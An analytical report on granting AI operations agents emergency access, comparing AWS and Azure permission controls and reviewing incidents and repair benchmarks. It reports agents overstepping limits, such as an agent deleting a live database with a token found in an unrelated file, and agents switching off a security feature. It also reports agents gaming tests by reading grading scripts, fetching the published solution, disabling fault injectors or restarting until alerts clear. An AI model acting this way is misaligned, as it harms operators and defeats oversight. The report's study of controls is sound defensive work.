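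The recipe gives the application this broad role because nobody can predict what will go wrong. That is reasonable for an account that a person uses once in a crisis, but dangerous for automation. Barrett and colleagues show the danger with a script that updates the configuration of web servers. If the script has a general-purpose login to those servers, a bug in it can take them all down, and a thief who steals its credentials controls every one of them. An agent adds to the risk because it chooses its own commands instead of running ones that somebody wrote for it.

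### What the alarm does to a person

The alarm on a break-glass account also makes people hesitate to use it. An engineer who takes the key from the safe knows that other administrators will get a message and that she'll have to explain herself, so she will probably first try any slower, ordinary way to make the repair. Barrett and colleagues describe a related effect of requiring a second approver, which discourages employees from making malicious changes because they risk disciplinary action.

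An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Its developers can instruct it to use the account only when everything else has failed, and it may usually comply. But its restraint depends on training and instructions, and a misleading log entry can defeat both. Counting the alarm as a deterrent for an agent would be a mistake without test evidence that the agent holds back.

The alarm still works as a detector, but it may come too late. In the checkout example, the engineer reached her laptop seven minutes after the page. If a colleague takes that long to respond to the alarm, a person typing one command a minute will have run seven commands, while an agent issuing one every ten seconds will have run 42. These speeds are illustrative, but they show how colleagues who could respond in time to stop a person may only be able to read what an agent has already done.

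There is also a case for involving the agent. Google warns from its own experience that people get confused when they have to use an unfamiliar tool under stress, which can make break-glass tools useless. An agent can follow a long written procedure at three in the morning without losing its place. That is a good reason to let it guide the engineer through the steps, if it is still running, while she keeps the break-glass credentials.

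### An emergency role for the agent, a last-resort account for people

An agent that is allowed to make repairs should have its own identity and emergency role. For the online shop, that could be an account that can restart the checkout service or roll back its configuration but can't read customer data or change anyone's permissions. The head of payments would own the account, and its controller would be somebody who understands the checkout but doesn't run the agent. The account would stay disabled until a person or an outside monitoring rule declared an emergency. If the agent misbehaved, staff could shut off its account without locking out any engineers, which they couldn't do if it used an engineer's account.

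The narrow role matters as much as the separate name. Rambo lists "all-or-nothing" design, in which emergency rights go far beyond what the situation needs, as a common audit finding. Companies may tolerate this when a few trained people hold the rights, but an agent could use any of them each time it chose a command. In SAP, role-based firefighting seems to suit an agent better, because the agent would log in under its own name. A company that already uses firefighter IDs can get much the same result by reserving one for the agent, without switching all its human firefighters to role-based firefighting.

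A separate identity gives attackers one more account to attack. Google warns that special accounts that normal access revocation doesn't cover are very attractive targets. That is a strong argument against a permanent, all-powerful agent account, but it applies much less to an account that is usually disabled, can perform only two or three actions and can be revoked in the normal way. The realistic alternative is for the agent to work through a human's account, which would give an attacker more access.

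The last-resort account should stay with people, because they need it when the agent or its platform has failed. To run, an agent needs a network, its own login and usually a language model hosted by another company. Microsoft advises removing as many dependencies as possible from these accounts, and an agent would add several. If Facebook had relied on an agent inside its own network during the October 2021 outage, the agent would have lost the same tools as the engineers, and it couldn't have travelled to a data centre.

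The agent may also have caused the emergency. If it changes a login policy and locks out every administrator, they need an account that the agent cannot control. So the agent should have no power over the last-resort accounts, the exemptions that keep them working or the alert that sounds when someone uses them. The role that Takayama gave AWS's agent in his test excluded identity and credential management, which is a sensible default for any agent that makes repairs.

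The hardest case is an outage in which the login system has failed, the agent still works and nobody can get to the safe for an hour. An agent with the last-resort account might save most of that hour, but the organisation would have to give it constant access to an account that controls everything. The organisation could instead let the agent's own role undo the most recent change to the login system, provided that the role works without that system and can't make any other change to it. If that fails, administrators with individual emergency accounts can use them remotely, according to Microsoft, instead of travelling to a safe.

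## Giving an agent extra access for one repair

The emergency role proposed for the online shop lets its agent do only two things: restart the checkout service or roll back its configuration. Someone must also decide how long the role stays active and how often the agent may use it. Companies usually put a time limit on engineers' emergency access. A time limit restrains software much less, and Microsoft and AWS have both built other limits into their agents.

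### Standing, time-limited and single-operation access

An agent with standing access to the checkout could roll back the checkout's configuration at any time, not only during an outage, and so could an attacker who had taken control of the agent.

Time-limited elevation gives an account extra permission for a stated purpose and withdraws it automatically after a set period. A firefighter ID that a company assigns for a few hours works this way. Nobody has to remember to remove the access, and a credential stolen after the period ends no longer grants the extra permission.

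The narrowest form of access covers one approved operation. For example, an agent submits a request to add a particular route to a particular network, a person approves it, and the system issues a temporary credential that can only add that route. Because the credential is so limited, it hardly matters whether it lasts five minutes or an hour.

### How much an agent can do in an hour

Suppose the shop gives an engineer and an agent the same access for 60 minutes. An engineer who makes one change every two minutes makes 30 changes before the access expires. An agent that makes one API call a second makes 3,600 calls in that time. An API is the interface through which programs control a cloud service, and a call is a single request to it.

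To hold the agent to 30 calls by time alone, the shop would have to cut the access window to 30 seconds, which is too short for many repairs. In a Microsoft example, restarting an application may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, so the access could expire before anyone knew whether the restart had worked.

The difference in speed matters even if the agent is as careful as the engineer. Suppose one change in 1,000 does serious harm, whoever makes it, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one serious error in the hour is then 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, for the engineer and 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 97%, for the agent. To be as safe over the hour, the agent would need a serious error rate per change about 1/120 of the engineer's.

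Agents often work more slowly than this, because the model has to reason between calls. At one call every ten seconds, the agent makes 360 in an hour, still twelve times as many as the engineer. It may also write a script that makes hundreds of calls without pausing to reason. The time limit is meant for cases where the agent has misdiagnosed the fault and keeps trying. A good agent would stop after the five or so calls that a rollback needs, so the length of the window would hardly matter.

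### Limiting the operation, the resource and the number of attempts

A single call can also do all the damage, so the most useful extra limit is on which operations the credential allows. If it only allows rolling back a configuration, the agent can't use it to delete a database, however many calls it makes. The permission should specify the version too, because rolling back to last year's configuration instead of last night's might break payments in a new way rather than restore them.

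The permission should also name the resource. Otherwise an agent allowed to roll back configurations could roll back the payroll system's configuration. The name has to distinguish the live checkout from its test copy, because an API may treat the two alike.

An agent can do damage just by repeating a permitted operation on the right resource. If each restart takes the checkout down for 30 to 60 seconds, an agent that restarts it every minute keeps it down at least half the time. The shop could allow one restart and one retry, then require the agent to hand over to the engineer.

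Access should also end when the incident closes. In the checkout example, the engineer approved the rollback at 02:27 and confirmed at 02:33 that payments worked. If access had been granted for 60 minutes from 02:27, the agent would have kept it for 54 minutes after the repair, enough for 3,240 calls at one a second. The agent must not control the incident record, because it could extend its own access by keeping the incident open. A fixed maximum of perhaps 15 minutes would end access even if somebody forgot to close the incident. If time runs out during a rollback, the system should let the rollback finish and refuse only new operations, since a half-finished rollback may be worse than either version.

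Cloud access policies can generally specify an operation, a resource and an expiry time, but they don't count uses. To allow exactly two restarts, the shop would need to put a small program between the agent and the cloud. The program would hold the credential, count requests and refuse the third. The agent must not be able to alter the program or reach the cloud without going through it.

These limits make the agent less useful for faults that nobody foresaw. An agent whose role only allows restarts and rollbacks can't repair a missing network route. One workaround is to set the limits after the diagnosis, when the agent has identified the operation it needs. AWS does this for every write, while Azure SRE Agent relies more on roles that the organisation assigns beforehand, and on an administrator's credentials when those roles aren't enough.

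### Azure SRE Agent can borrow an administrator's credentials

Azure SRE Agent has its own identity in Azure. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels of access, and the organisation chooses one when it creates the agent. A Reader agent can look at resources and logs. A Privileged agent can also change the types of resource, such as container apps, that Azure finds in the groups assigned to it.

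The run mode is a separate setting, and it determines whether the agent asks before it acts. In Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a Review-mode agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to press "Approve" or "Deny", while an Autonomous-mode agent makes the change and then reports it. The agent needs the right permissions in either mode, so there are four possible cases when it wants to change something in Azure:

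| Does the agent's own identity have the permission? | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Asks an administrator to approve, then makes the change | Makes the change, then reports it |
| No | Asks to borrow an administrator's credentials | Asks to borrow an administrator's credentials |

An "autonomous" agent with only Reader access therefore can't restart anything at three in the morning until an administrator wakes up.

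Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and a new agent starts in that mode. But each incident response plan, which sets how the agent handles a class of incidents, has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. An organisation that creates an agent in Review mode and accepts the defaults in its first plan could end up with an agent that changes production without asking, provided it has the permissions. The agent-wide setting applies only where a plan has none of its own, so switching the whole agent back to Review after an accident would leave that plan in Autonomous mode.

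Microsoft calls borrowing credentials "on-behalf-of" access. If a Reader-level agent tries to give an overloaded application more capacity and Azure denies the request, the agent explains the failure and asks an administrator to click "Grant permissions". If the administrator agrees, the agent reruns the command with their credentials. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account can grant this access. The button's different label can help administrators notice that they are lending their own access, not just approving a change.

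In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses the borrowed token for every operation until the task ends, then returns to its own identity. It can't use the token in other tasks. This is better than granting access for a fixed hour, because the access ends with the work. But the administrator has seen only one command, and the token remains available for all the later ones. In Review mode, the agent should still ask before each later write, while in Autonomous mode the administrator's single approval appears to cover them all.

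Choosing Reader access can give the agent more power in a crisis than choosing Privileged, because a Reader agent can borrow an administrator's credentials. A Privileged agent can change particular types of resource, while an agent with borrowed credentials can do whatever the administrator can do within the scope shown in the request, which may be far more. Microsoft lists creating a role assignment among the commands that the agent can run. If the administrator may assign roles, the agent could use the borrowed credentials to give its own identity a permanent role. It would be safer for on-call administrators to lend credentials from an account that can change only the affected service.

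Azure SRE Agent also has built-in limits. It refuses "delete" and "remove" commands, and all commands to Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. It won't modify a resource locked as read-only. These rules stop some of the worst errors but not every harmful command. For example, an agent could take the checkout offline without deleting anything, by reducing it to zero running copies.

Even at Reader level, Microsoft gives the agent a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, Azure's unit for grouping a customer's resources. If the shop used Azure's monitoring to declare emergencies or end the agent's access, the agent could alter the rules meant to control it. The shop should keep those rules somewhere the agent can't reach.

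Review mode requires approval only for direct operations on Azure, so an agent can take other actions, such as sending an email, without approval. Microsoft describes agents that start workflows in GitHub Actions, which many teams use to release software. A workflow can change production just as a direct command can, so an organisation should also apply one of Microsoft's separate tool policies, which can make the agent ask before using a tool or block its use entirely.

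### AWS gives its agent one approved operation at a time

AWS starts with a broader role and narrows it for each change. To let DevOps Agent take directed actions, a customer registers a role for each account and then turns the feature on. AWS's ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every operation on every resource except in nine services, most of which manage accounts, identities or credentials. In those nine, it allows only a few read-only operations.

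AWS's guide to directed actions calls this role a "ceiling". Before making a change, the agent pauses and asks an operator for approval. AWS's developer reference page *ApprovalAction* shows that the answer applies to one paused request, which AWS then resumes or rejects. If the operator approves, AWS issues a temporary credential with a session policy, a second set of rules that applies only to that session. The policy covers the approved operation and resources, and AWS builds it only from its own list of supported operations. AWS's *Document history* shows that AWS documented session policies as a guardrail for the agent in May, before the agent could make changes.

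Built-in limits apply on top of both policies. The agent won't delete a server, database or storage bucket, even if the role permits it and the operator has approved it. AWS wants operators to delete these themselves, with their own credentials. The agent also won't change permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do, because they constrain the agent. And it won't pass a role to another service, for example by launching a server that has its own access rights, because this could indirectly give the agent more access.

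The agent can therefore do only what all three sets of rules allow:

Effective permission = role policy ∩ session policy ∩ built-in limits

The symbol ∩ stands for overlap, so the agent can take an action only if its role permits it and the approval covers it.

### A firewall rule that AWS blocked and a route that it allowed

Takayama's August 2026 test, published on the blog of the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, shows how the policies combine. He attached the ready-made role and tried the repairs in the first two rows below. The other two rows follow from AWS's rules.

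| Operation | Role policy allows it? | Session policy allows it? | Built-in limits allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the firewall rule | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Add the network route | Yes | Yes, once approved | Yes | Carried out |
| Delete a server | Yes | Makes no difference | No | Refused |
| Change a permissions boundary | No | Makes no difference | No | Refused |

In AWS's console, Takayama found that the session policies included the operation for adding a route but apparently not the one for adding a firewall rule. The right repair was to restore the firewall rule, so in a real outage the operator would have had to do it by hand from the agent's plan. AWS may have left the operation out because a badly written firewall rule can expose a database to the internet, but this also prevents the agent from making a common type of repair.

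Two demonstrations can't establish how reliable these limits are. Takayama didn't try to trick the agent, and he relied on AWS's description for the claim that deletions are refused. The role can also fail if settings are missing. On 14 October, AWS released a template with all the settings the role requires, so that directed actions "no longer fail at credential time". An approved change can't go ahead if AWS can't issue the credential, so a team should test the process with a harmless change before it needs a real repair.

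When a customer enables directed actions, AWS can no longer rely on the agent's inability to change resources as a protection against malicious instructions hidden in logs. Protection then depends on the session policy, the built-in limits and an operator who reads the request. The agent can write and run its own code during an investigation, but AWS limits that code to read-only operations in the customer's account, so the agent cannot use it to make changes without the operator. Customers can also connect their own tools, which may not have the same controls.

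Operators' approvals need limits too. AWS gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example labels for approval buttons. If operators see a "Broader" button, someone in a hurry could approve more than the repair needs. Operators who log in through AWS's identity service can stay logged in for up to 12 hours by default, so anyone who found an unlocked laptop could approve changes until the login expired. An organisation can shorten that period, and should for anyone who approves repairs.

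### Comparing the two products

Measured against the limits that the shop needs, AWS's directed actions are much tighter than either way of making changes in Azure:

| Limit | Azure, agent's own identity | Azure, borrowed credentials | AWS directed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Whatever its roles allow, except built-in refusals | Whatever the administrator may do, except built-in refusals | The approved operation |
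| Resource | The resources or groups assigned to it | What the administrator can reach, within the requested scope | The approved resources |
| Number of attempts | No fixed number | No fixed number within the task | One approval for each write |
| Expiry | None, since the access is standing | The end of the investigation task | The end of the temporary session |

Neither product ties the agent's access directly to the closing of the incident. Azure's borrowed token comes closest, because an investigation task usually ends at about the time the incident closes. This link matters less for AWS, because a leftover credential that can only add one route is nearly useless.

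AWS's precision makes repairs slower. If a repair needs twelve writes and the operator takes 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals add six minutes to the outage, whereas an Azure administrator might click once. Operators who have approved eleven reasonable requests may also read the twelfth less carefully. AWS's method is clearly better for a repair of one or two steps. For longer repairs, a good compromise would be to approve a written plan of exact operations and issue a credential that can carry out each of them once. The operator would read only one request, and the agent still couldn't perform any operation outside the plan.

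AWS's ready-made role is too broad. The session policy reduces the risk, but only if one company's software is correct every time. AWS tells customers to restrict the role to the operations they want the agent to perform. If the shop did this, a fault in the session policy could expose the checkout but not the payroll system.

### Kiro and the outage of AWS Cost Explorer

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act on a user's behalf, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

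Several employees also described an incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to the newspaper, AWS treated the tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers in both cases did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

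Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the December interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

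Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The company considered the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. According to The Decoder, it said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". That is compatible with its later denial if the incident happened in an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon didn't explain in its statement what happened.

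The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions without choosing between them. That seems right, since the newspaper's several sources were anonymous and Amazon, which has the internal records, also sells Kiro. Both sides agree that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had too much access, but they disagree about whether the tool's choice was a cause. Both could be right, because the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are correct, Kiro chose it. Amazon argues that a person could have made the same deletion, but a person might not have chosen to.

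Who is right matters less for access control, because a role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented the outage either way. Limiting the same role to an hour probably wouldn't have. Amazon later required peer review for production access, but the reviewer still has to notice that the role is too broad.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies and other rental businesses. The case shows how fast a deletion can be and what an over-broad credential can allow. It reveals little about emergency procedures, because the agent wasn't dealing with a production incident.

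The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. This required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete live data. A single API call removed the volume and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

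A 60-minute limit on the token would not have prevented the deletion, because the token would still have had 59 minutes and 51 seconds left. A limit on the number of calls would not have helped either, because the agent needed only one. Restricting the token to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and so would restricting it to the staging environment, if Railway had enforced that boundary.

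Crane complains that every Railway token effectively grants full access. Railway disagrees, and in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, but its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's token covered the whole account. Still, the project tokens appear to limit where a program can act more than what it can do there, so Crane's objection that a token for managing domains can also delete databases has some merit.

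The agent's own permissions hardly mattered, because it used a token that belonged to a different task. A company can give its repair agent a narrow role and still lose a database if the agent can read a stronger credential in a file, so the agent has to run somewhere without such files. Microsoft's ban on Key Vault commands guards against the same danger. Railway now offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through it, but an agent that finds an old token elsewhere can bypass that connection.

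Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. After the deletion, the agent wrote a "confession" saying that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken those rules. A language model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but the rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". A company therefore also needs limits that the agent cannot change.

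Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company knew of the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the recovery period applied only to the dashboard. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, but Crane had already restored a three-month-old backup.

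Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, reports that Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. With this "soft delete", the volume disappears from use, but Railway keeps the data until the delay ends. This protects customers regardless of which token the agent finds or why it deletes the volume. However, the service still goes down at once, and somebody has to notice before the 48 hours end. If an agent deleted a rarely used database on the Friday evening before a long weekend, the delay would end on Sunday evening.

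## How often agents diagnose and fix incidents correctly

Narrow permissions and deletion delays limit the damage from a wrong repair. How much power to give an agent within those limits depends on how often it is right. An agent can be right about one part of an incident and wrong about another. For example, rolling back iLert's network policy would have restored the status pages but reopened the security hole. A test should therefore measure separately whether the agent finds the cause, whether it restores the service and whether it damages anything else.

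### How researchers break a system and grade the repair

Researchers build a realistic test system and break it on purpose, which they call fault injection. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) runs complete applications, such as a social network and a hotel booking service, on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run and restart their programs. Simulated users send requests throughout. In one of the 90 problems, a script gives the service that handles user accounts the wrong network port, so requests to it fail. Other problems introduce buggy code or make a disk return errors.

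The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, then makes its repair and reports that it has finished. A language model grades the diagnosis against the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent blamed the component that failed first rather than one that failed as a result. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Scripts written for each problem then check that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

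Half of the tests also include brief disturbances that go away by themselves ("noise"), such as a component that crashes and restarts. Real systems produce these constantly, and an agent must not mistake them for the cause of the outage.

Two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, also test agents on live test systems. In *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of the SRE scenarios. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised the best result on AIOpsLab's 86 tasks from 41.9% to 66.3%. Both figures count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A benchmark can start each attempt from the same broken system, but in a real outage the second attempt starts from whatever state the first one left. Without the benefit of repeated attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3% of 63 of the AIOpsLab tasks.

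Clark and colleagues also found ways to pass the older tests without repairing anything. In both benchmarks, the program that injected the fault ran as an ordinary component, so an agent could find it and switch it off. In ITBench, an agent could pass eight of 18 mitigation problems by restarting components until the alert cleared, even though the defect remained. Restarting can be a reasonable mitigation in production, but a benchmark that accepts it every time is a poor test of whether the agent understood the incident. SREGym hides the injector and checks the state of the system instead of the alert.

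### Agents often repair a fault that they have misdiagnosed

Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, an SRE agent that some of them had helped to build. Each agent attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without. The figures in brackets are for the runs with noise:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
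|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired more faults than any other agent, but about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. In other runs it noticed that the fault persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. Stratus averaged 3.82 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right.

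In production, each extra attempt is another change to a system that is already failing. If the online shop allows its agent only one restart and one retry, the agent will miss some of the repairs that Stratus got credit for. Limiting attempts makes an agent safer, but it also means the agent's benchmark score will overstate how often it fixes incidents in production.

A wrong diagnosis matters even when the repair works, because a human approver relies on it. In SREGym, the agent with the most accurate diagnoses was still wrong in more than a quarter of its runs, and in 37% of runs with noise.

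Noise misled the agents because they pursued the first plausible anomaly. In several runs they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to that anomaly. Engineers make this mistake too, but an approver who reads only the agent's summary may never see the evidence it dismissed.

### Unfamiliar failures

Of the 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 resemble those, and 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. The agents do much worse on these 13 than on the 34 older problems. Without noise, the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair falls from 63.7% to 17.9% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code, and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex.

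One new problem makes a disk return intermittent errors. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. In another problem, a hotel booking service gives up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retries each one up to 30 times. A short burst of load delays the requests, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. In failures of this type, agents usually found the aggressive retry settings or the shortage of capacity, but none connected the two.

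Claude Code nevertheless repaired about three-quarters of the new failures. Without noise, about 62% of these repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The numbers are rough, with only 13 problems and three runs each, and Claude Code even diagnosed more of the new failures correctly with noise than without. They still support the argument that a familiar remedy can work on an unfamiliar fault, but they don't justify letting an agent choose freely among powerful remedies, because Claude Code often misdiagnosed the faults it repaired.

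### Newer models repair more but leave work unfinished

By late 2026, the models in the SREGym tests were no longer the strongest available. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 combinations of coding agent and model, including several newer ones, on 12 tasks. These include removing a crashed database server from a cluster and recovering a damaged database. Agents had full administrator rights, usually for 30 minutes, and nobody intervened. Each combination attempted each task three times. These are the top three and two of the weakest:

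| Agent and model | Average score | Perfect attempts out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 28 (77.8%) |
| Cursor CLI, Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 27 (75.0%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83.1% | 26 (72.2%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 13 (36.1%) |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5% | 13 (36.1%) |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 got the best combined result in SREGym but came 16th in InfraBench, far behind the same agent with Fable 5. SREGym's published scores therefore probably understate what the best agents can now do. It is hard to say by how much, because InfraBench had only 12 tasks and included no OpenAI models.

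Diagnosis remains difficult for newer models too. In ITBench-AA, a revised version of ITBench, a model receives recorded alerts, events and traces from an incident and must identify which components caused it. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote the benchmark's 59 incidents based on real events. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reported that every frontier model scored below 50% at the benchmark's launch in May. In late November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* was 56.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, took the fewest steps per incident but wasn't among the top three. The scoring differs from SREGym's, so 56.2% doesn't show a decline from Claude Code's 72.6%.

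InfraBench also tests whether repairs last and whether agents clean up afterwards. Across all 18 combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair survived a restart or similar event. If a repair disappears at the next restart, the outage returns, perhaps after the agent's emergency access has ended. Agents passed only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, which look for leftover settings, files and open incident markers, but that figure comes from just two tasks and may not hold more widely.

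One of those two tasks reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry, which blocked the server's users. The strongest attempts typically passed 14 of 15 checks, restoring access to the data but leaving the incident marked as open. At the online shop, the agent's access should end when the incident closes, so the same failure could leave an emergency role active until its maximum time ran out.

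### Which benchmarks penalise damage

InfraBench's scoring penalises harm. Its checks cover whether the original data are intact and neighbouring servers are still reachable. An agent that breaks its test environment doesn't get another attempt, and if the damage stops the checks from running, the attempt scores zero. In the university task, some agents lost marks because they fixed the identity mismatch but cut off another server.

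These checks can still miss a dangerous method. Gao and colleagues therefore had a language model review the commands the agents ran and report the findings separately from the scores. Of 16,511 recorded commands, 27 kept a warning flag. Agents used 22 of these to probe the test itself, for instance by looking for the grading scripts or, in one case, fetching the published solution. Three of the remaining five were destructive, including deleting live database copies. The other two switched off a security feature across a group of seven servers because one of its rules was in the way.

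Claude Opus 4.8 issued one of the two commands that switched off the security feature. It was also the only model with a perfect average score on that task, so the attempt that included the command must have received full marks. An organisation that looked only at the score would not have known that the feature had been switched off.

The small number of flags isn't an estimate of how often agents do harm. Gao and colleagues had logs for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and they warn that a missing flag doesn't prove anyone reviewed the command. Agents can also do harm while investigating, before they start the repair. In the database recovery task, opening the database too early can erase the log needed to restore it. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once.

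SREGym penalises damage only if it makes the system fail the health checks. Its headline results cover diagnosis, repair, time and computing effort, but don't report harm separately. An agent that restored a service and deleted its backups might still pass. ITBench-AA can't measure damage because its agents work on recordings.

### Google measured faster engineers

Evidence from production is much thinner for repairs than for diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and help with diagnosis, but substantially less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs.

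Google's best-known figures belong to the first group. During an incident, one of its systems suggests a likely cause and ways to verify it. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that this reduced the average time to mitigation by 10% in an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the suggestion. A second system builds a dashboard for each incident from automated checks that product teams wrote. It reduced the average time to mitigation by roughly 44% on "supported incidents". The paper doesn't describe an A/B test for that figure, and the supported incidents are presumably ones that somebody understood well enough to write checks for.

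Both figures measure how much a system helps human engineers. An engineer can discard a wrong suggested cause after losing a few minutes, so a system that is often wrong can still save time on average. An agent acting alone might carry out a repair based on the same wrong suggestion and prolong the outage. The 44% saving for engineers therefore can't be used to predict what an autonomous agent would save.

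Google has an agent called AI Operator that repairs systems. It needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it has "successfully run across thousands of incidents". They don't give the share that it repaired, and an agent can run without crashing and still not fix the incident.

Google's internal grading counts a proposed rollback as correct only if it names the exact program and version in the reference answer. These answers come partly from on-call engineers, who accept, correct or reject a suggested record of the fix when they report an incident as mitigated. This collects expert judgements with little effort, but a tired engineer may accept a record that is only nearly right, which would make the agent's measured accuracy slightly wrong.

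### A network operator claims over 90%

Malik (2026) makes the most direct claim for autonomous repair in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a system that repairs routers, switches and other network equipment at "a major cloud provider". One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human help, in minutes instead of hours. He also reports that it makes unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and that none has affected customers.

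These results are impressive if they hold, but Malik discloses little about how he obtained them. He says the company introduced the system gradually over "multiple months". He doesn't state how many incidents his evaluation covers, which categories count as well understood or how incidents were assigned to the human comparison. He also doesn't report an outside check on whether the repairs worked.

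The number of incidents matters most for the safety claim. If none of *n* independent repairs causes harm, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate of harm at no more than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 1% after 300 harmless repairs and 0.01% after 30,000. "No cases" is consistent with either limit, and the difference matters a great deal to an operator that makes thousands of repairs a month.

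The system also attempts only incidents that its first agent judges to be within its abilities, and it escalates cases that look new or in which its confidence is low. Most companies should copy this design, but it means that the 90% comes from incidents that suited the system. Microsoft claimed only "up to 50%" for its general-purpose Azure SRE Agent, which handles a wider range of problems.

### The builders grade their own agents

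Production evidence is scarce across cloud systems research. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) mapped 1,794 studies on the reliability and scaling of cloud systems, most of which don't concern AI agents. Of the 1,003 studies whose setting he could determine from the abstract, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment, 66.2% used prototypes or test systems, and the rest used simulations. The 15.8% includes studies that replayed recorded data without running anything in production. Balasubramanian worked alone and had a language model apply his criteria, so the percentages are approximate. He names dependable agentic operations as one of the main research gaps.

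The few published production results for agents that repair live systems have another weakness. The company that built the agent also chose the incidents, decided what counted as a success and published the result. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have the incident records or access to the systems. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and AI, so they benefit commercially from good results.

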